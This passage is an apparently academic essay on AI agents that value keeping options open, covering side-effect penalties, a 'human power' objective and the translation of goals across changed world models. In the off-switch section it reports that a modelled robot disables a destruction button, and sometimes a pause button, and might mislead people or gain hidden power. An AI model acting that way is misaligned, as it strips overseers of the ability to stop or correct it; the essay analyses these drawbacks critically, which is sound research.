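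This result also gives options a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to the agent's current best guess about its reward, where p is the chance of correction at each step. The weight is 1/9 if that chance is one in ten and 1/99 if it is one in a hundred. It falls to 0 as p approaches 0, although Turner and colleagues write that it grows without limit. The fall to 0 fits their finding that an agent whose correction is infinitely far off can do no better than maximize its average reward.

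They also tested an older method, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for any increase or decrease in its ability to do a set of random tasks. The agent learned its true objective at step 10 of an episode. In a box-pushing world, the penalized agent did better than an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In a world where it could bump into a pacing person, it did better on only 493. The penalized agent hadn't solved the model's decision problem, so these results support the method of scoring agents more than they support the theorem.

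The options in this model are the agent's own, which is a problem if it shares its surroundings with people. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent protecting its own ability to achieve things may prevent people from correcting it. Krakovna similarly warned on the AXRP podcast that an agent that still has some interference incentive might take control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from closing off options.

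### Paying an agent for people's power

One response is to count people's options instead of the agent's, and to make them the whole objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that has no task of its own and forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It has a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how she would act if she had each of them. The follow-up paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives much of the measure from axioms. It has five steps:

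1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate C, the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it, discounted for delay. This takes into account her mistakes and what everyone else, including the robot, will do.
2. Her power in bits is log₂ Σ C², where the sum runs over her possible goals. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be sure of reaching any of them has 3 bits. The axioms require an exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham favor 2.
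3. Combine the power I of different people into −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ is a positive number that sets how much the least powerful count.
4. Combine these totals over time and over chance events in a way that penalizes unequal periods and uncertainty.
5. Choose actions that lead to more long-term power more often, without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization, and they use it because any measure of power is likely to miss something important.

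Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have 1 bit, a choice between two guaranteed outcomes. The sum in the third step is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other person gains. The robot therefore won't take away one person's last choice to give the other more options.

Squaring C makes the robot favor reliable options, sometimes too strongly. Suppose a person has two possible goals. If she can be sure of one but has only a 10 percent chance at the other, the sum is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. If she has a 60 percent chance at whichever she tries for, the sum is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so the robot prefers the first case. But if she is equally likely to want either goal, her chance of success is 0.55 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A planner unsure of her goal would average C, not its square, so the measure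 isn't simply Kreps's formula applied to someone else's options.

The 2025 paper includes one simulation, in which a locked door separates a person from part of a small gridworld. The robot doesn't know which square she wants to reach, and counts every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing the person's goal, though the simulation tested only one person and one obstacle.

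### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham derive the other behavior they describe from proofs about toy models and from informal argument. One result is that the robot limits the length of menus, because a person who makes mistakes is more likely to pick the wrong item from a long one. When the exponent on C is 2, the robot offers about e^b − 1 items, where b measures how reliably the person chooses. If b = 2, she has about 0.6 bits of power with two items, 1.1 with six and 0.6 again with twenty, so the robot offers six, whereas an agent that counted options would offer as many as it could.

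The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot would ask once. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can achieve more when they can predict its responses, and it would usually divide resources equally.

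Its treatment of off switches is more troubling. In most versions of the model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people are too likely to press it. In one numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. If the robot expects her to use the pause button more than about one time in eleven when she can, it disables the button, so people would lose the ability to stop the robot just when they most wanted to.

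Heitzig and Potham list other drawbacks. The robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if the truth would make them coordinate badly. It might also do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it informs. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase the measure of total human power, but this defense depends on how good that measure is.

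The measure also leaves out independence, which gave the strongest case for valuing options as an end. It estimates what people can achieve given what the robot will do, so an option that the robot could withdraw but won't counts in full. A person whose every option depends on the robot's continued help can therefore score as highly as someone who needs no help, much as a slave with a kindly master may have many options. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could assume a small risk of breaking down or even turning against people. That would give it a reason to leave them able to manage without it, but only as a precaution against that risk.

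### An end for the robot and a means for its designers

Suppose a woman spends the evening at home. Her front door may or may not be locked from outside, and she never tries it. What happens is the same in both cases, but her power is greater if the door is unlocked, because she could have reached goals outside. Even if we tell the robot that she doesn't want to go out, it will still prefer the unlocked door, because it doesn't take her actual goals into account. The human-power robot therefore has a modal value and passes the same-traces test for valuing options as an end.

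The robot's designers may value people's options only as a means. Heitzig and Potham hope that the objective will make AI systems safer and people better off. But they also cite moral arguments for a duty to empower others, some of which don't depend on good results. A designer who accepted one of those arguments could give the robot the goal of empowering people and also value that goal as an end herself.

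Krakovna and colleagues justify the future-task bonus by appeal to future tasks, but their agent receives the bonus whether or not another task ever arrives. It therefore values options as an end, even if its designers don't. Only an agent that will actually learn a new objective values them purely as a means. Yet Turner and colleagues' theorem shows that, until it learns that objective, its best policy is also the best policy for an agent rewarded directly for keeping options open, so we can't tell the two agents apart by watching them walk around the vase.

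If both agents learn that no further task is coming, the one that was waiting for a new objective sets p, its probability of a further task, to 0 and takes the short path through the vase. The agent with the fixed bonus still goes around it. This detour is wasted if the news is true, but it protects the vase if the news is false. So even designers who care about options only as a means have a reason to reward them directly, because they don't trust the agent's forecasts of what people will want.

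The future-task bonus and the human-power objective both depend on what someone could still reach, so they are modal rewards of the kind that Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 covers.

### When the possible goals are wrong

Even if every state counts as an equally likely goal, the result depends on how the designer describes the states. If a description includes the position of every air molecule, the robot can hardly ever return to a state, whether or not it breaks a vase. Krakovna agreed on the AXRP podcast that a useful measure of side effects can't be neutral about values. She gave the example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which is harmless if the water is ordinary but may not be if it is special. Human preferences could enter through the description of the states or through the weights on future tasks.

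Suppose going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.05, β is 1, and each task involving the vase would be worth 1 if the vase were whole. If such tasks have a probability of 0.2, the robot should make the detour, but it will break the vase if the designer sets the probability at 0.01. She could also set probabilities too high, and the robot would then make long detours to protect rubbish. But the proof that the baseline removes interference does not depend on the probabilities F(i). In a deterministic world, even a badly chosen F gives a robot without a task no reason to depart from the baseline.

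An agent that starts with the wrong objective can recover when it later learns the true one, if people can still correct it, but it can't recover options it has already destroyed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over objectives is hard to specify, and hope that methods for limiting side effects will work reasonably well without an accurate distribution.

The human-power robot depends more heavily on its list of goals, because the list determines everything it tries to bring about. Heitzig and Potham point out that a list may divide some goals into many more variants than others. Suppose it includes "go outside" once and "watch a film" separately for every film. A person who can go out or watch any of 1,000 films scores log₂ 1,001. If the robot adds two films and locks the front door, she scores log₂ 1,002, so the robot has a reason to lock her in. It has no baseline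 to discourage this, and it never learns that she would rather go out.

Their axioms require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so the list covers every outcome, but they don't determine how much each one counts. They consider making every state a goal of its own. The weights would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world, so a model with a separate state for each film would produce the same mistake.

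A more promising suggestion of theirs is to weight the goals by probability and let the robot update the weights as it observes people. Evidence that the woman often goes out would then count against locking the door. But as the robot became more certain of her goal, it would give her other options less weight. If it became certain of a single goal, it would maximize her chance of reaching that goal and protect other options only as a means to it.

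Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that a robot with some other objective would have to avoid actions that lower people's expected power. With the faulty list of goals, the constraint would still allow the robot to add two films and lock the door, but it would no longer give the robot a reason to.

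## What is lost when an agent's goal is carried into a new model of the world?

A well-chosen goal can stop working when an agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the motion of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, so its utility function assigns no value to anything in the model. The agent has to restate its goal in the new model's terms before it can plan.

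An agent could avoid the problem by scoring only its sensor readings, because the list of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings instead. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the goal with a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and has the agent find the part of its learned model that fits. This fails if nothing in the model fits the description. De Blanc's own method translates the whole utility function at once by comparing the structure of the two models.

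### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's models have a finite number of states, which the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both models have the same actions and possible readings, but their states and probabilities differ.

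The translation uses a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If φ(o | n) is the probability that φ gives to old state o when it starts from new state n, the translated utility is an average:

U_new(n) = Σ over o of φ(o | n) × U(o)

If φ maps a new state entirely to one old state, the new state gets that old state's score. If φ divides a new state equally between two old states, the new state's score is the average of theirs.

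To find φ, de Blanc also sets up a map ψ from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other:

- For every action and every new state, we can translate the state with φ, let the old model predict what the action does, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts.
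- The same should hold for every action and every old state, with the new model making the prediction.
- After translation, each model should also predict nearly the same sensor readings as the other.

De Blanc measures each gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p/q), where p is the probability a model gives to a result and q is the probability we get by translating. The divergence is 0 if p and q are equal for every result, and infinite if the translation rules out a result that is possible in the model. A computer program then looks for the φ and ψ that make the total divergence smallest.

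This amounts to asking for a bisimulation between the two models, or as close to one as they allow. The method compares states action by action, so a state from which the agent can step back is a poor match for one from which it can't. This keeps much of the branching structure that a comparison of traces would ignore. But the method doesn't use the utility function, so φ may blur a distinction that matters a great deal to the agent but hardly affects any prediction.

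### The corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other squares have 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares.

The two models don't have the same traces. Three steps to the right take the agent from one end to the other in the old model, but the journey takes four steps in the new one. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. Different runs ended with different maps, and the best of ten gave this φ:

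| New square | Matching old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third square instead. In the old corridor, the third square from the left is also the second from the right, but in the new one these are squares 3 and 4. The map gives square 4 a score of 1 and square 3 a score of about ½, so the agent will stand next to the right end. Nothing in its old utility function shows whether it wanted that.

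De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if a step in one model lasts longer than a step in the other.

### Matching whole histories

A simpler method matches histories instead of states. Let f assign to every trace t of the new model a trace f(t) of the old one. Trace-level translation gives each new trace the score of its counterpart:

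U_new(t) = U(f(t))

An agent that changes its model needs both a goal and a model to plan with. Translating the goal determines how good each trace is, while translating the model determines which traces the agent can bring about and how reliably. An agent that uses trace-level translation for its goal ignores branches when it scores traces, but it can still plan with every branch of the new model.

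An agent with a utility over traces loses nothing this way if its new model is accurate, every new trace has a counterpart under f, and f doesn't merge traces that the agent values differently. The agent then recalculates the option values from the new branches by backward induction. For example, when Anna learns that the bridge floods twice as often as she thought, the option value of the valley road doubles without any change to her goal.

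The agent loses nothing if the new model is more detailed. If Anna learns to tell two kinds of asphalt apart, she can treat a trip over either kind as the old trip and give it the same score. But a less detailed model can lose distinctions that the goal depends on. Suppose a customer scores coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and her new model records only "hot drink". A score of ½ is right if half the hot drinks are coffee, but it's wrong as soon as the proportion changes. And if the new model contains something she has never considered, such as a drink made from seaweed, she has to judge how good it is, because she can't work that out by translating her old scores.

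Even if the goal is translated perfectly, small errors in the new model can matter. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) discusses an agent that wants to stay in a good state forever. An action that is certain to keep it there succeeds with probability 1, but an action that fails one time in a million each time it is used succeeds with probability 0, because it will eventually fail. No finite number of trials is sure to distinguish the two. Littman and colleagues soften such goals by letting them expire at random. If the goal has a one in ten chance of expiring at each step, the less reliable action succeeds more than 99.99 percent of the time, so confusing the two does little harm.

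### Models that allow the same traces

Suppose an agent simplifies its new model to save memory, and treats two models as interchangeable if they allow the same traces. A coffee drinker who does this can't tell the rigged drinks machine from the open one. At the rigged machine, she expects to get coffee, worth 1 to her, on every visit, but gets it only half the time. If each drink costs her the equivalent of 0.7, she expects to gain 0.3 per visit but loses 0.2 on average.

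The agent keeps her goal but loses the information she needs to work out the instrumental value of having a choice. At the open machine, she can give coffee any probability from 0 to 1 by varying how often she presses the coffee button, while at the rigged machine the probability is ½ whatever she does.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "trajectory lottery" for the probabilities that a policy gives to traces. Write L(M) for the set of all the lotteries that an agent's policies can achieve in model M. The highest expected utility it can reach there is

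max over P in L(M) of Σ P(t) × U(t)

If two models have the same set of achievable lotteries, every utility over traces gives them the same value. An agent can therefore swap one for the other without losing any option value.

For finite models, the converse also holds if the agent may have any utility over traces. Suppose the agent can achieve some lottery P in M but not in M′. It can toss a coin to choose between two policies, so L(M′) contains every mixture of its members, which makes it convex. A flat surface can therefore separate P from L(M′), and the equation of that surface gives each trace a score such that P has a higher expected score than anything in L(M′). An agent with those scores as its utility would value M more than M′. In the drinks machine example, it is enough to score coffee at 1 and tea at 0.

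For planners that care only about what happens, a model therefore has to preserve the set of achievable lotteries and nothing else. This is also enough for risk-averse agents, provided they rank policies only by the lotteries they produce. Subramani and colleagues include objectives of this kind among the 17 they compare.

### A model made for one goal

An agent that is sure of its goal can use a less detailed model of the world. At every step, a planner adds the expected reward for that step to the discounted average value of what comes next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value states, if this calculation always gives the same result in both. For a customer who likes tea and coffee equally, a model that confuses the two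 drinks can be as good as one that doesn't.

If she later comes to prefer coffee, though, her model will lack the information she needs. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and values grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one. If the sets include every policy and value, only a perfect model is equivalent. So an agent that expects its goal to change should keep more detail in its model than its present goal requires.

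Grimm and colleagues also show that when an agent lacks the capacity for a perfect model, the model that best fits its observations may be the wrong choice, even if another model of the same kind would be exactly right for its planning. De Blanc's method risks a similar mistake because it selects a map only by the map's predictions.

### Checking that nothing has gone missing

It can be impossible to check whether two models have the same achievable lotteries. In *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) ask whether every strategy in one model has a counterpart in another that gives all traces the same probabilities. They prove that this question is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can answer it correctly for every pair of models. This holds even though each model has finitely many states, because the models can run for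 any length of time. The question becomes easy if the second model leaves the agent no choices, because there is then only one lottery to compare with.

Comparing only what follows each fixed sequence of actions misses the value of reacting to news. For the woman with the umbrella and sunglasses, "take the umbrella" leads to a good day half the time whether she chooses before or after she sees the weather. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a stronger test that also uses fixed sequences. It sorts states into groups and checks whether two states in a group have the same rewards, and whether every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for the rewards and groups that follow. It splits the groups that fail and repeats the test until no group needs splitting. The result is a bisimulation.

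Bisimulation is a safe standard for simplifying a model. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies it to an agent's histories. Two histories are equivalent if each action leads, from both, to the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same distribution over groups of equivalent next histories. An agent can merge equivalent histories, such as ones that differ only in the background of a video image, and still find a policy that is optimal in the full model.

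But bisimulation can be stricter than a planner needs. The two single-button vending machines, one where the coin determines the drink and one where the button does, aren't bisimilar. Yet if a customer gets each drink with probability ½ from either machine and can't change those odds, an agent with a utility over traces can treat the machines as the same.

In some worlds, models with the same traces also have the same branches. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) proves that trace-equivalent models are always bisimilar in the class of domains it studies. The same is true of any two models with a single starting state in which every action has exactly one result, because what has happened so far determines the present state, and the traces that can still follow show all of its branches. The rigged drinks machine is different because inserting a coin can lead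 to either of two states.

### Old numbers in a new model

An agent may also go wrong by carrying over rewards that no longer fit its goal. Programmers often write a goal as a list of rewards for single steps, which they adjust until the agent behaves well. Littman and colleagues point out that these rewards often need changing when the environment changes, even if the goal stays the same.

In their example, an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. One path always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. On the other, the agent enters a bad state with probability p and stays there forever, and otherwise reaches the goal without entering one. The second path is better for any p below 1, because it achieves what the designer wants with probability 1 − p and the first path never does.

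Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The second path then has the higher expected reward only if

r × (0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

When p is 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, no penalty works, because raising r penalizes an agent that gets stuck even more than one that touches the bad state briefly. An agent given r = 0.2 for the old environment would therefore take the wrong path in the new one. Littman and colleagues solve this by having the agent remember whether it has already touched a bad state, so that only the first touch counts. The goal is then a condition on the whole trace, and it stays the same for every p.

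Estimates of how good it is to be in a state depend even more on the old model. Backward induction calculates them from everything the agent could do next, so they already include the old option values. An agent that carries over these estimates, rather than just the utilities, and doesn't plan again will value options that no longer exist.

### A door that locks behind you

A courier stands in a lobby with a parcel that she can deliver to either of two offices. Delivering to the office through the door is worth 1. Delivering to the office at the end of a long corridor is worth 0.8 because it takes longer. The offices are connected only through the lobby. In the courier's old model the door opens from both sides, but in her new model, which is accurate, it locks behind her. In both models she can walk the corridor in either direction.

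After she makes the delivery, there is a probability q of a second task in the lobby, worth another 1 if she can get back to do it. In the old model the door is worth 1 + q and the corridor 0.8 + q, so she should always use the door. In the new model the door is worth only 1, so she should use the corridor if q is more than 0.2.

The new model removes the traces in which the courier comes back through the door and adds none, so each remaining trace can be its own counterpart and keep its old score. That is enough for a courier who cares only about what happens. If q is 0.5, the corridor is worth 1.3 to her and the door 1, so she takes the corridor. If q is 0.1, the corridor is worth only 0.9, so she takes the door.

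A second courier expects no further tasks but counts being unable to return to the lobby as a loss of 1. In the new model she can't return after going through the door, so that route is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and she should take the corridor for 0.8. But in her old model she could return from anywhere, so the penalty never applied and she scored a delivery through the door at 1. If she translates her goal by matching traces, the door keeps its score of 1 and she walks through it.

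| Courier | Door | Corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task with probability 0.5, plans in the new model | 1 | 1.3 | Corridor |
| Second task with probability 0.1, plans in the new model | 1 | 0.9 | Door |
| Second task with probability 0.5, keeps value estimates from the old model | 1.5 | 1.3 | Door |
| Minds being locked in, applies the penalty in the new model | 0 | 0.8 | Corridor |
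| Minds being locked in, keeps the scores from the old model | 1 | 0.8 | Door |

Both couriers who keep old numbers choose the door by mistake, but they need different remedies. The courier with outdated value estimates has an intact utility function, so she only has to plan again. Planning again doesn't help the courier with outdated scores, because she has lost part of her goal.

The loss may not show in the courier's behavior. Suppose the courier who minds being locked in also has an even chance of a second task. With her old scores she compares 1 for the door with 1.3 for the corridor, so she takes the corridor, as she would have with the penalty. She walks through the door only when a second task becomes unlikely. Someone who watched her only on days when a second task was likely would conclude that the change of model had preserved her goal.

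The error can also make an agent too cautious. If the door locked in the old model but not in the new one, matching traces would leave the door with a score of 0. The courier would then avoid a harmless door and get 0.8 instead of 1.

### Carrying over the rule

Matching states by de Blanc's method does not reliably preserve the courier's penalty, even though the method takes branching into account. In her old model the lobby scores 0, the office behind the door 1 and the office along the corridor 0.8. The map φ can only give the locked office an average of these scores. It could produce the correct score of 0 by treating the locked office as the lobby, but that 0 would not come from the penalty for being locked in. If she counted being locked in as a loss of 2, the correct score would be −1, which no average of the old scores can reach.

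The method does at least show that something has changed. Suppose the courier can see which room she is in. To fit her sensor readings, φ has to match the locked office with the office behind the old door. But the old model predicts that stepping back takes her to the lobby, while the new one predicts that she stays where she is, so no choice of maps can reduce the total divergence to 0. An agent could treat a large remaining divergence as a warning that its translated scores may be unreliable, and avoid the states responsible until someone had checked them.

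To preserve the goal itself, the courier has to carry over her rule (subtract 1 if she can't get back to the lobby) instead of the scores. She needs a map of states to find the lobby in her new model, and then has to use the new branches to work out which states she can return from. Skalse and Abate's modal rewards have the same form as her rule, and their Theorem 3 shows why scores that were right in the old environment aren't enough.

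If the new model is bisimilar to the old one, with the same probabilities, matching states is enough to translate even a modal value, because all the same things remain possible. But in that case the agent has learned nothing new about its options. A modal value needs careful translation when some options turn out to differ from what the agent believed.

### Labels that have to stay true

If the courier instead adds the label "can return" to her states, her goal becomes a utility over labeled traces. Whether that goal carries over to the new model as easily as any other depends on how the translation handles the labels.

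If she matches traces by places and actions alone, she gives the locked office the old office's label, which was true there but is false here, and the door again scores 1. If she also requires the labels to match, a delivery to an office without the label has no counterpart, because her old model contained no such office. She avoids both problems only if her utility function is a formula that covers cases the old model ruled out, such as "1 for a delivery through the door, minus 1 if the label is missing", and she works out the labels from the new model before applying it. The door then correctly scores 0.

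So a label is safe if it stays true in the new model, and copying it there doesn't guarantee that. It helps if the agent can see the label. If the courier's sensors included van Glabbeek's lamps, which light up for each action possible next, de Blanc's method would try to match offices that offer the same next actions. But the lamps show only one step ahead, so if the lock were on a second door further along the way back, the lamps in the office wouldn't show it.

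### New words for the same options

Working out a rule again in the new model can also change what the agent values, because models differ in how finely they divide the world. Suppose an agent values the number of drinks on offer, and its new model distinguishes green tea from black tea. A machine that used to offer tea and coffee now seems to offer three drinks, though only the agent's description has changed. The agent can correct for this by counting new options as one if they match the same old option. But if the machine also offers cocoa, which the old model lacked, the agent has to decide whether cocoa is a separate option or a variety of something it already counts.

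A wish to be able to go back is easier to translate, because it refers to a particular place. The courier can count as back in the lobby when she reaches any state in the new model that matches the old lobby, even if the new model also records how the chairs are arranged. The match must preserve whatever made the lobby worth returning to. If she wanted to return for the second task, a lobby that has closed for the night doesn't count.

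Independence from other people's power is the hardest to carry over, because the new model may not show who controls what happens. Suppose Anna's rule is that nobody should have the power to overrule her, and she learns that something at the junction would stop her from turning left. Her new model might record this as a person who has decided to stop her, or as a barrier that comes down when she turns. Both descriptions allow the same steps, so even a bisimulation would match them unless it also compared who controls each step. Her rule applies only to the person, so if her model leaves out who is in control, she will treat a person stopping her as an ordinary obstacle.
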